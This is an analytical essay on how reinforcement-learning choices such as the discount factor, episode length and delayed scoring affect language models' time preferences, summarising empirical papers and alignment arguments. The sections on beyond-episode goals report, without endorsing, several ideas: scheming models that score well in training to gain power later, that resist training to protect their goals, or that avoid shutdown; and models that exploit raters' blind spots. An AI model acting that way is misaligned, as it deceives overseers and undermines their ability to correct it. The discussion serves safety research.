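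The size of the training steps can greatly affect a preference. Suppose a model answers "later" 49% of the time and "sooner" 21%, and the other 30% of its replies are unusable. The grader gives 1 to either answer and 0 to an unusable reply, so "later" makes up 70% of the acceptable answers. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) derives the policy closest to the original at any chosen success rate. To raise the success rate, this policy makes successful responses more likely and failures less likely, but keeps the relative proportions within each group. At a success rate of 99%, "later" would still make up 70% of the acceptable answers.

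Plain gradient ascent gives a different result if each of the three replies has its own logit, an adjustable number that sets its probability. The gradient for each logit is the reply's current probability times the difference between its score and the average score, which starts at 0.7. The first update is proportional to 0.49 × 0.3 = 0.147 for "later" and 0.21 × 0.3 = 0.063 for "sooner", so the initially more common answer gains faster even though the grader gives both the same score. The last row below shows the result of following the gradient in very small steps until only 1% of replies are unusable.

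| Policy | "Later" | "Sooner" | Unusable | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49% | 21% | 30% | 0 |
| Closest policy with 99% success | 69% | 30% | 1% | 0.31 |
| Gradient ascent to 99% success | 89% | 10% | 1% | 0.42 |

The KL divergence is only moderately larger in the last row, but "later" now makes up 90% of the acceptable answers. These exact numbers would not carry over to a real network, which shares its weights across replies. The example still shows that a model can end up with a much stronger preference than it began with while its KL divergence from the reference model stays fairly small. Here, training amplified an existing preference, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the grader had rewarded patience.

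The formula for π* does not determine how a model responds to prompts that training never covers, but results from Shenfeld and colleagues are relevant to such prompts. They compared how models internally represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a scale where 1 means that the trained and starting models group the paragraphs the same way, similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. A model's answers about money would plausibly stay much the same after a similar run on maths problems, even without a KL penalty. Researchers could check this by asking the same questions about money before and after the run. None of the benchmarks that Shenfeld and colleagues used included questions about payments at different dates, and they say that the behavior of much larger models is unknown.

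## Arguments about goals that outlast the episode

A model that adopted its undiscounted training objective as its own goal would be indifferent to delay within the episode and to anything that happened afterwards. Whether trained models adopt this goal depends on how they generalize, which the objective alone does not determine. Most writing on this question relies on thought experiments and a few experiments on very small agents.

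### Where an episode really ends

Carlsmith distinguishes the incentivized episode from the intuitive episode. The incentivized episode is the period over which training penalizes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. The intuitive episode is any natural-looking unit that developers reward at the end and decide to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a user's conversation with a chatbot. The two often coincide, because developers tend to reset the environment after each intuitive episode and a model's actions in one usually have no obvious way of affecting the next. But the length of the incentivized episode depends on which events can influence the updates to the model, not on what developers call an episode. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, nothing after 1 July can influence an update, so the incentivized episode is at most six months long and may be far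 shorter.

Even a conversation with one reply can have a long incentivized episode. Suppose a student asks a chatbot on Monday how to prepare for an exam on Friday. The chatbot can reassure her that she already knows the material or send a dull revision plan of the same length. If a rater scores replies on the spot and gives the reassurance 0.9 and the plan 0.6, training favours reassurance. Suppose instead that the developer waits for the exam results and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If 40% of reassured students pass and 70% of those with a plan do, the average scores are 0.4 and 0.7, and training favours the plan. Both versions have one reply, one terminal reward and γ = 1, but the incentivized episode ends on Monday in the first and runs until the results in the second.

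Late scoring therefore makes training depend on calendar time, which γ cannot do, but it adds no discount. A pass counts for 1 whether the exam is on Friday or next spring, provided the developer waits for it, and anything after the scoring date counts for nothing. This sharp cut-off does not resemble the hyperbolic curve that researchers fit to human choices.

The developer could also ask an experienced tutor to predict on Monday whether each student will pass. If the predictions were perfect, the updates would be the same as those based on the real results. *Scheming AIs* excludes predictions from its definition of the incentivized episode, because the exam has not yet influenced anything. By this definition, the episode that uses the tutor's predictions ends on Monday, but it favors the same reply as the episode that uses the real results and ends on Friday. A short incentivized episode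 therefore does not guarantee short-sighted behavior.

### Rewards in the next episode

If a model can give up some reward now to earn more in later episodes, training might seem to reinforce that trade. In Carlsmith's example, an agent chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. An agent that always gives would collect 10 points on almost every day, while one that always takes would collect 1 point a day.

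Carlsmith's understanding, which he calls hazy, is that ordinary policy-gradient algorithms (a family that includes PPO and GRPO) nevertheless learn to take the point. Yesterday's choice determines whether today's options are worth 10 and 11 points or 0 and 1, but taking the point earns one more in either case. The algorithm has no step that credits today's choice for the higher rewards that yesterday's choice made available.

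He remains unsure about agents that don't know which kind of day it is, since a lucky day might reinforce whatever the agent happened to do. Luck seems to cancel out if today's choice is independent of yesterday's. Suppose good and bad days are equally common, the agent gives half the time, and the average score is 5.5. When the agent gives, its score is 4.5 above average on a good day and 5.5 below on a bad day, which comes to 0.5 below average overall. Taking comes to 0.5 above average, so the agent learns to take.

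Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested agents in a similar game. Cooperating lowered an agent's current reward by half a point and raised its next reward by a full point. The agent's policy was a single number that set its probability of defecting, and they set γ to 0 so that only the current reward would count. Agents trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, almost never learned to cooperate.

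Two other training methods did produce cooperation under the same rewards. Population-based training regularly replaces the worst fifth of a group of agents with copies of the best fifth. Cooperative agents benefited from their own earlier choices, so they scored well and spread. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of each action's reward. In three of five runs, Q-learning agents kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time, because agents that usually cooperated had mostly tried cooperation under good conditions. Krueger and colleagues largely removed the effect by rotating agents through copies of the environment, so that no agent benefited from its own earlier cooperation, but this did not work well in their simulation of news recommendation.

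A discount factor of 0 therefore doesn't guarantee short-sighted behavior, nor does a factor of 1 guarantee far-sighted behavior. The usual training methods for language models, though, seem fairly unlikely to reinforce success across episodes, because they use policy-gradient algorithms and one reply normally has no effect on the next training prompt. This would be less certain for a model that kept training on conversations with returning users, whose later requests might depend on its earlier replies. Laboratories also select among finished models and training methods over longer periods, but Carlsmith expects this selection to have a weak influence compared with gradient descent.

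### Long goals with the same score

A model can learn a goal that outlasts the episode even if training never rewards anything that happens after the episode ends. Carlsmith's main argument for this in *Scheming AIs* is that goals don't come with time limits by default. If a model has five minutes to solve a maths problem, it might learn to want the problem solved, even if that takes longer than five minutes. Training updates won't favour the time-limited goal as long as both goals lead to the same written answers.

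*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) formalizes this idea. It defines the training-compatible goal set as all goals consistent with the rewards in training, and assumes that the agent learns one of them. It then proves that an agent facing a new choice about whether to be shut down is likely to avoid shutdown. However, a network may learn some of these goals much more easily than others, and the rewards alone don't show which.

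Carlsmith also doubts that models in training think in calendar time. An office assistant might learn that it has 100 clicks per task, while the hours those clicks take vary with the speed of the simulation or the user's replies. He thinks this makes long-term goals more likely, because a goal confined to the episode has to end at a particular calendar time. That conclusion is debatable, since a model that considered a task finished after its hundredth click would have a short horizon in practice. Some goals have no time horizon, as when a model cares only that its reply is honest and not about the reply's effects.

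The opposing argument is that training does penalize a goal that outlasts the episode whenever the model gives up reward for it. Suppose the maths model calculates that spending its five minutes on an open letter urging future mathematicians to work on the problem makes an eventual solution more likely. It submits no solution and scores badly, so training makes such letters less likely. Developers can also create these conflicts deliberately. For example, they can offer a model that collects gold coins the chance to give up some now for more after the episode, and train it to refuse.

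This protection against long goals depends on how often the conflict arises. It will rarely arise for a model that answers maths questions and cannot act afterwards. If a conflict occurs in one episode in 10,000 and lowers that episode's score by one point, the long goal lowers the average score by only 0.0001, which noise could easily hide. An agent with an email account and 50 turns has many more ways to put effort into later results, so training has more opportunities to penalize the long goal.

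Deliberate conflicts also work best before a model understands that it is in training. A model that understands this might refuse the later coins to keep training from changing its goal. Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it seeks reward in training as a way for it or other AIs to gain power later. A schemer's long-term goal would lead it to score highly, so gradient descent could in principle turn a short-term goal into a long-term one. But gradient descent works in small steps that each have to improve the score, and a slightly longer-term goal may not give a model any reason to scheme. Carlsmith compares this to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. In his example, no tiny change to the man's synapses would make him plan for the distant future. Carlsmith doesn't rule the process out, since people have had similar intuitions about the evolution of eyes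 and been wrong.

The disagreement is partly about which goals networks learn when several earn the same reward. Researchers could train agents on tasks with no conflict between present and later coins, then introduce the conflict and count how many agents give up present coins for later ones. They could also repeat this with different episode lengths to test whether longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, as Carlsmith expects. He accepts that training on month-long episodes puts no more direct pressure on a model to care about distant galaxies than training on five-minute ones, but he thinks longer episodes give the model more practice at reasoning about distant consequences. He also has a vaguer intuition, which he says he can't justify, that a model trained to care about a month is more likely to extend its concern indefinitely.

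### Raters who look ahead

Developers may want a model to pursue a long-term goal, such as maximizing a company's profits over the next year, but waiting a year to score each attempt would be far too slow. Carlsmith expects them to score short-term decisions by how well they seem likely to turn out. If the raters judge well and are hard to fool, the model may score highest by aiming at long-term profit, even though each incentivized episode lasts minutes.

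The model could instead learn to aim at the ratings. Carlsmith describes an AI that cares only about the immediate reward for each suggestion it gives a user who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year. If the user can recognize a good next step but can't think of one, the AI's best way to earn its reward is to suggest steps that lead to the billion. It would produce excellent long-range plans without caring how they turned out, so a model's skill at long-range planning is poor evidence about its goal horizon.

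Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis, because reward is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. Researchers have since looked for it in frontier models. But a model that seeks reward need not be short-sighted. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* distinguishes a model that seeks reward only in the current episode from one that seeks it for a larger "self", such as every model with the same weights.

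Developers also have less control over which long-term goal they instill when they train on predicted results instead of actual ones. In Carlsmith's example, raters can tell that a strategy will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will also do a lot of harm to others. A score based on the actual results after three years could take that harm into account.

A model that aims at outcomes and one that aims at ratings will choose differently where raters have a known blind spot. If a model has evidence that the plan raters prefer will fail, it should recommend another plan if it wants profit and the preferred plan if it wants a high rating. The comparison works only if the model believes that raters will score its answer and haven't seen the evidence.

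### What harmlessness training teaches

Most chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, often in short episodes where only a single reply is scored, as in Anthropic's 2022 recipe. Carlsmith points out that developers still intend this training to produce concern about distant events. They want a model to refuse to help build a bomb even if nobody will set it off for a decade, and they would not want it to help with a short-term task in a way that poisoned the drinking water a century later.

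The model may not learn to care about what its developers intend. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it and need not become something the agent wants. Turner imagines a person who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the robot's habits of spotting trash and carrying it to the can. The robot was not thinking about the button, so it has no particular reason to start wanting button presses. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably give up completing the task if it could get the reward anyway, and he doubts that training usually produces one.

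In harmlessness training, a high score for refusing a request for help building a bomb strengthens whatever led to the refusal. That could be concern for people ten years from now or a habit of refusing requests that mention explosives.

One objection to Turner is that training selects for agents that get high reward. He replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent is rewarded only at a goal and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Critics answer that reward and success sometimes diverge in practice because human raters make mistakes. Where they do, a model that tracks the raters' judgment will outscore one that tracks the task. This point is strongest for tasks that humans judge poorly and weakest for tasks with a reliable automatic check.

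Turner's argument weakens the inference from far-sighted ratings to a far-sighted goal, and equally the inference from a short episode to a short-term goal. The end of the episode limits what affects reward, but a model that doesn't pursue reward has no special reason to care about that limit. A robot that has come to value tidy rooms may also want the room to be tidy tomorrow. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, observes that a reward-seeker, a collection of context-dependent habits and an agent with an almost arbitrary long-term goal can all behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. High training scores alone therefore can't show which of these a model is.

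Harmlessness is one of the easier cases to test. Researchers could keep a request the same and change only the date of the harm, then add innocent-sounding requests that would lead to a contaminated aquifer in 2090. A model that refuses only when it sees alarming words would miss the danger in these requests, while one that cares about people in the distant future should recognize it if it understands the chemistry. But even consistent refusals would show only that the model is unwilling to help contaminate the water, and it may still have no plan to keep the water clean.

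### Long-term aims in human text

A model could also pick up long-term aims before reinforcement learning begins, from the personas it learns in pretraining. *Scheming AIs* draws a parallel with evolution, which has run for only a few billion years and so can't have selected for concern about events a trillion years away, yet some people have that concern. Carlsmith suggests they may have reached it by reflecting on a jumble of desires and deciding what they really wanted, and that a model might do the same.

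He doubts that this human example is a good guide to AI systems. Many people never examine their desires so systematically, and those who do often still choose short-term goals. He also worries that AI safety researchers who care about the far future may overestimate how naturally other minds would come to care about it. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* calls the effect of reflection the most important thing missing from the 2025 account, which is based on the behavior that training favors.

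Human text also contains plenty of short-term aims, and reinforcement learning on short tasks never rewards a long-term aim for succeeding after the task ends. That is a reason to doubt that training strengthens inherited long-term aims, but it doesn't show that training removes them. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left their models' abilities outside the training task almost unchanged, and goals could persist in the same way. Turner's argument doesn't settle whether they do, since he says he had not yet tried to analyze how starting from a pretrained language model affects it.

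Comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning would show whether training had added or removed a long-term aim. The comparison would need tasks in which the model can give something up to influence later outcomes, because a pretrained model can write a convincing speech for a character with long-term aims, such as a cathedral builder, without being disposed to pursue those aims itself.

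### Scores that change after the event

Some AI safety researchers expect developers to revise rewards long after short episodes end. A developer could give an hour of coding a best-guess reward immediately, then lower it months later if the program crashes a customer's server. Training could continue in the meantime, and the later corrections would improve the model's long-range planning. Supporters of this argument conclude that even one-hour episodes could produce models that care about outcomes months away.

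Sceptics argue that models will probably end up more short-sighted than the leaders of the companies that train them, because near-term results are easier to train on and competing companies will favour fast feedback. They also object that a model that wants to avoid hurting people, rather than to get reward, would not care about later changes to its score. Supporters answer that changing the score later works whatever the model wants, because it makes an action that led to a crash less likely.

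The supporters are right that the incentivized episode extends to the latest event that influences an update, even if the model wrote its reply in seconds. But this doesn't imply that the model will value reward over longer periods. It might instead acquire a more far-sighted version of an ordinary aim, such as keeping users happy.

The size of the effect also depends on how many scores the developer revises. In the exam example, suppose the developer replaces Monday's rating with the exam result for a random fraction f of the replies. The average scores are then

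reassurance: 0.9(1 − f) + 0.4f = 0.9 − 0.5f

revision plan: 0.6(1 − f) + 0.7f = 0.6 + 0.1f

The plan scores higher than reassurance only if the developer follows up more than half of the replies. If the developer follows up a tenth of them, reassurance still scores higher, 0.85 to 0.61, even though the incentivized episode now runs until the exam results. An occasional correction matters more if it is large or if the initial ratings are close. The published recipes described earlier score each run when it ends. It is not publicly known whether leading laboratories revise scores later.

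Researchers could test the generalization by training one copy of a model on Monday's ratings and another on the exam results, then giving both an unrelated task with delayed consequences. If the second copy gave those consequences more weight than the first did, far-sightedness would have generalized beyond exams. A third copy, trained on the tutor's predictions of the exam results, would show whether the delay in scoring itself matters. If the tutor predicted every result correctly and the runs were otherwise identical, the second and third copies would be the same, because the updates depend on the scores and not on when they were assigned.

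## Experiments that change the discount factor

If the discount factor γ shaped a model's attitude to time, changing γ in training should change how the model behaves. In 2025, three groups of researchers trained small and medium-sized language models with different values of γ, on maths problems or a guessing game. They were trying to make models faster or more accurate rather than to explain patience.

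### A discounted terminal reward

A discount on the final score determines how much more accurate a longer strategy must be to match the expected return of a shorter one. At γ = 0.999 per token, a correct answer that scores 1 has a return of about 0.82 if it takes 200 tokens and about 0.67 if it takes 400, so the longer strategy has to be right about 1.22 times as often.

The last column below shows how accurate the longer strategy must be to match a shorter one that is right 70% of the time.

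| γ per token | Return, 200 tokens | Return, 400 tokens | Accuracy needed at 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 70% |
| 0.9999 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 71.4% |
| 0.999 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 85.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.018 | Out of reach |

The effect reverses for negative scores. Some graders give −1 for a wrong answer, which at γ = 0.999 is discounted to −0.82 after 200 tokens and −0.67 after 400. A model that is going to fail therefore gets a higher return by writing more.

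### Shorter reasoning at the same accuracy

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, used a discount to shorten the reasoning that models write before they answer. Their theory starts from a policy's success rate p and the average length L of its successful responses. For γ close to 1, the expected return is roughly

J_γ ≈ p [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

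As γ approaches 1, the term with L shrinks towards zero, while a difference in p keeps its full size. Accuracy then comes first, and length only decides between equally accurate policies. The main theorem makes this exact for right-or-wrong scores and responses of limited length. It concerns policies that are optimal for every γ between some threshold and 1, which mathematicians call Blackwell optimal. Such a policy π* satisfies

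p(π*) = max p(π)

L(π*) = min L(π) over all π with p(π) = p(π*)

The policy has the highest accuracy available and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful responses on average. Finding it is a shortest-path problem in which each token is a step and the destination is a correct answer.

Below the threshold, discounting starts to reduce accuracy. In a version of the paper's toy example, suppose a careful strategy always reaches the goal, taking three steps 80% of the time and four steps otherwise. A gamble takes two steps but works 90% of the time. The gamble has the higher return when γ is below about 0.92.

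The theorem guarantees that a safe γ below 1 exists, but this γ may be too close to 1 to shorten anything in practice. Ayoub and colleagues derive a worst-case bound on how close it must be. For a problem with ten states, one starting point and no randomness, the bound puts γ within about 10^−154 of 1. They instead search for γ by trial, lowering it until training accuracy begins to fall below that of the undiscounted run.

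Their training score for a response is

R = γ^K r_e + r_f

Here r_e is the score for correctness, r_f is the score for correct formatting, and K is the number of tokens between the tags that mark the model's reasoning. The final answer and the formatting carry no discount. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell by about 0.5 to 1 percentage points when the discount covered the whole response instead. The model sometimes left out tags that the grader needed or dropped zeros from long numbers.

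This discount multiplies the final score, and GRPO credits that score equally to every token, so early tokens keep their training signal. The discount only changes how responses to the same prompt compare with one another. Ayoub and colleagues also used a KL penalty, because a model rewarded for brevity can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. They regularly replaced the reference model with the current one, so the penalty slowed the model's changes without keeping it close to the original model.

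The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. They also trained Qwen2.5 14B and Microsoft's Phi-4 on part of a larger maths collection and tested them on four other sets. Discounted models write less per attempt, so the researchers gave them more attempts where needed to make total training tokens comparable.

| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
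|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 217.6 | 170.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125.4 | 108.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491.3 | 385.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328.4 | 257.7 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.00% | 61.00% | 1,134.3 | 716.3 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.00% | 19.33% | 1,263.9 | 800.1 |
| Phi-4, Minerva | 28.46% | 29.85% | 553.7 | 318.1 |
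| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.91% | 35.67% | 1,059.9 | 707.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AMC 2023 | 50.00% | 59.50% | 737.5 | 582.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AIME 2025 | 10.00% | 10.67% | 891.4 | 699.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Minerva | 27.21% | 27.43% | 522.1 | 437.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Olympiad | 35.13% | 34.76% | 797.6 | 684.0 |

Responses became 13 to 43% shorter in every row. The results for the two smaller models are more reliable because each averages three training runs with ten evaluations per run. The larger models had five evaluations each, and some of the tests are short. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so Phi-4's gain there is fewer than two extra problems.

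The accuracies match partly because of how the researchers chose γ. For each model and dataset, they took the discounted runs whose training accuracy was at least as high as the undiscounted run's and reported the one with the shortest responses. When they varied γ for Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K, lower values reliably shortened responses but could also reduce accuracy, as the exchange rate predicts.

### Fewer turns in a guessing game

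Liu and colleagues compared per-turn discounts in a game where the agent guessed a hidden number between 1 and 50 and learned after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range each time. Lower values of γ led to fewer turns and moved play closer to the optimum, which the researchers put at log₂(50), or about 5.6 turns. That figure is approximate, since perfect binary search needs at most six guesses and 4.86 on average.

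In the sample games, the agent trained at γ = 0.9 guessed 25, 12, 18, 21 and 23, which left 22 as the only possible number. The agent trained at γ = 0.999 used all ten guesses without finding the number, and its tenth guess repeated an earlier one.

The discount factor determines how much more an early win is worth than a late one. At γ = 0.9, a win on the sixth turn is worth 0.59 at the first turn, and a win on the tenth is worth 0.39. At γ = 0.999, the values are 0.995 and 0.991, so the agent gains almost nothing by finishing early.

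This doesn't fully explain the failure at γ = 0.999. Binary search would have won every game within ten guesses, so it would have beaten the agent's strategy even without a discount. The lower γ probably also made the good strategy easier to find, because it gave quick wins clearly higher returns than slow ones. It is therefore hard to tell in this game how much of the improvement came from a preference for speed and how much came from better learning.

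The per-turn discount did not penalize the agent for long turns. Before its final guess, the γ = 0.9 agent wrote a numbered explanation of how each earlier answer had narrowed the range.

### Separate discounts for separate rewards

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, gave two rewards different discount factors in the same training run. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on long solutions written by another model, in which it often tried an approach, found a mistake and went back, then trained Llama on maths problems with PPO. One reward, given at the end, depended on whether the answer was correct and how long the response was. The other was a small penalty on tokens in repeated passages, because models had learned to pad their reasoning on hard questions with repetition.

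The credit for the token at step t was

A_t = Σ_l (γ_c^l c_{t+l} + γ_p^l q_{t+l}) − V_t

Here c is the correctness reward and γ_c its discount factor, q is the repetition penalty and γ_p its discount factor, and V_t is the critic's prediction. The researchers expected a lower γ_p to help because it concentrates the penalty on tokens near the repetition. At γ_p = 0.99, a token 100 places before a repeated passage gets 37% of the penalty, and one 1,000 places before gets almost none. With no discount, a sound first step is penalized as much as the last token before the repetition.

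| γ_c | γ_p | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

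A mild discount on the penalty improved three of the four accuracy scores, but discounting the correctness reward hurt performance. With both discount factors at 0.99, the model did worse on every test than it had before reinforcement learning.

The lower γ_c also made the model give up on approaches that didn't quickly lead to an answer. Yeo and colleagues measured this by counting the word "alternatively", which became more frequent as γ_c fell. In an extract from the run with γ_c = 0.99, the model tries to solve an equation by considering its fixed points, then whether a function can be inverted, then a search for roots. It drops each idea within a sentence or two.

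They suggest that only the tokens shortly before a correct answer received much reward, so the model undervalued the earlier steps that led to it. They compare this to delayed gratification, which in people means giving up a smaller reward now for a larger one later. The comparison is loose, because the model never had to choose between an early reward and a late one.

This also helps explain why Ayoub and colleagues could discount correctness without such damage. They discounted the score of the whole response, so all its tokens still received equal credit. Yeo and colleagues discounted token by token, so at γ_c = 0.99 a step 1,000 tokens before the answer received 0.00004 of the reward. Their models also wrote long chains of reasoning, whereas responses in Ayoub and colleagues' GSM8K and MATH experiments averaged under 500 tokens.

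### How λ can shorten answers at γ = 1

PPO can also shorten a model's answers when there is no discount. A λ below 1 weakens the signal that early tokens get from the final score, because the signal is multiplied by λ^n for a token n places before the end. *VAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance, notes that with the common setting of 0.95, this factor is about 0.006 for a token 100 places from the end.

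In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 32B on competition maths with γ = 1, λ = 0.95 and no KL penalty. The grader gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and ignored the reasoning. Although nothing in this objective favoured short answers, the model's responses became much shorter soon after training began, and its accuracy fell.

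Yuan and colleagues traced the collapse to the critic, which they had copied from a reward model, as is common practice. A reward model learns to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. When it serves as a critic, its prediction therefore rises as the response nears completion, and PPO credits each rise to the token just generated and, to a lesser degree, to the tokens before it. If the prediction rises by 0.001 per token, a token far from the end gets credit for about 20 of these rises at λ = 0.95, or 0.02 of undeserved credit, while one near the end gets credit for only a few. The researchers measured this bias towards early tokens and concluded that it led the model to write shorter responses.

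To prevent the length collapse, they trained the critic before the language model. They collected responses from a fixed copy of the model and taught the critic to predict the actual final scores. The collapse then disappeared.

They also thought λ was harming the critic during training. When λ is below 1, the critic's targets for early tokens consist almost entirely of its own later predictions, because little of the real score reaches those tokens. They therefore set λ to 1 for the critic and tried several values for the language model, with responses limited by an 8,000-token context.

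| Training method | λ for the critic | λ for the language model | AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| PPO with a pretrained critic | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3 |
| PPO with a pretrained critic | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| PPO with a pretrained critic | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| PPO with a pretrained critic | 1 | 1 | 29.4 |

Pretraining the critic prevented the collapse, which is fairly strong evidence that the critic's starting point caused it. The separate harm from λ is less certain. The paper lists a run without separate λ values, but its scores on AIME (29.4) and a set of science questions match the last row's, so it may have used λ = 1 throughout. In that case, it doesn't show what λ = 0.95 does to a pretrained critic.

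The last row also shows that removing the decay everywhere doesn't give the best results. With λ = 1, each token's credit includes all the noise from the rest of the response, and the model learns less well. A λ of 0.95 doesn't necessarily make a model short-sighted if its critic is accurate, because a good critic's prediction rises as soon as a token improves the chance of a correct answer. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) similarly argues that a critic trained on full returns keeps a link to the distant reward whatever λ the language model uses.

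*VAPO* sets λ according to the length l of each response, using λ = 1 − 1/(αl). If α were 0.05, λ would be 0.95 for a response of 400 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. Credit would then reach back about 20 tokens in the short response and 500 in the long one, or about 5% of each response.

According to the survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), Open-Reasoner-Zero trained models using ordinary PPO with λ = 1 throughout, γ = 1 and no KL penalty, and the models' responses grew longer, rather than collapsing, as their scores improved. Two undiscounted PPO recipes therefore changed response length in opposite directions, so a model whose responses become shorter during training has not necessarily been rewarded for brevity.

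### From tokens to dates

These experiments show that γ can change a model's length preference within an episode, whether length is measured in reasoning tokens or turns. Ayoub and colleagues measured accuracy and response length, Liu and colleagues measured returns and turns, and Yeo and colleagues measured accuracy and how often the model switched approach. None of the three groups measured stated time preference or goal horizon.

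The paired models of Ayoub and colleagues would be a good starting point for testing whether a discount on tokens generalizes to money. Both models in a pair start from the same model and train on the same problems, but only one is trained with a discount. Researchers could ask both about payments at different dates, requiring single-letter answers so that reply length doesn't affect the results, and estimate each model's discount rate k. If k differed more between the discounted and undiscounted models than between training runs with the same γ, the discount would have generalized.

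A null result would leave open whether other kinds of training could have this effect. In maths problems and the guessing game, the quickest success is also the best one, so the model loses nothing by hurrying. A stronger test would train agents at several values of γ on games where waiting earns a larger reward, like the one imagined earlier, and then ask them the same questions about money.

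## Experiments that change the episode or the reward

With γ held at 1, researchers can still make a model work longer or stop sooner by changing how many turns it gets or how its score depends on length. Some have also done this by accident, through a detail in the GRPO formula.

### Raising the turn limit in stages

*AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models as agents in five settings: websites, question answering with a search engine, a crafting game, a grid world and a simulated science laboratory. The agent got one score between 0 and 1 at the end of each run. The objective had no discount and a KL weight of 0.001. A run could last between 4 and 20 turns, depending on the setting.

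ScalingInter-RL, a method from Xi and colleagues, starts training with a low turn limit and raises it in steps. They had found that agents given a high limit from the start reasoned redundantly and took pointless actions, while agents kept at a low limit explored too little.

On the search questions, they compared the rising limit with fixed limits of 5 and 10 turns. The 10-turn agent earned more reward at first, but its performance soon collapsed. The 5-turn agent learned steadily and then levelled off. The agent with the rising limit started slowly but finished highest. The researchers blame the collapse on noisy returns, the difficulty of crediting single actions in a long run, and overfitting to useless habits.

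The table gives the percentage scores of the model with 7 billion parameters.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary training | Rising limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites (WebArena) | 9.76 | 22.00 | 26.00 |
| Search questions | 18.75 | 34.00 | 38.25 |
| Crafting game (TextCraft) | 42.00 | 89.00 | 91.00 |
| Grid world (BabyAI) | 66.67 | 92.22 | 96.67 |
| Science laboratory (SciWorld) | 1.50 | 50.50 | 57.00 |

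The rising limit helped on every test, though far less than training itself did. Some of the gains were small. The website test has 50 tasks, so a gain of four percentage points is two tasks.

These scores measure only success, but the sample runs give some idea of how long the agents worked. In one task, the agent had to find a popular post on a Pittsburgh forum and subscribe to it. The trained agent hit an error page, went back, searched for the forum and finished by its seventh action. The untrained model ran longer because it got stuck, clicking on the same piece of text from its fourth action to its fifteenth, when it ran out of turns.

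Undiscounted training also left some agents wasting turns and others stopping too early. Some reached the right web page and then kept clicking, hovering and scrolling without extracting the information. In the laboratory, an agent that had to compare several animals stopped after looking at a chameleon egg.

### Recovering from mistakes

Extra turns seem to help trained agents mainly when something has gone wrong. The evidence comes from *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on four kinds of task, with a reward only at the end. They then tested the original and trained models with the usual number of turns or fewer. The prompt included the number of turns left, and a task counted as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded.

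The table shows results for the model with 4 billion parameters. The last column refers to a second training method, described below.

| Task and full limit | Turns allowed | Original model | Trained at the full limit | Trained at varied limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzle, 70 turns | 25% | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 |
| | 100% | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| Programming, 10 turns | 25% | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 |
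| | 100% | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| Tool calls, 24 turns | 25% | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| | 100% | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| Database queries, 10 turns | 25% | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 |
| | 100% | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

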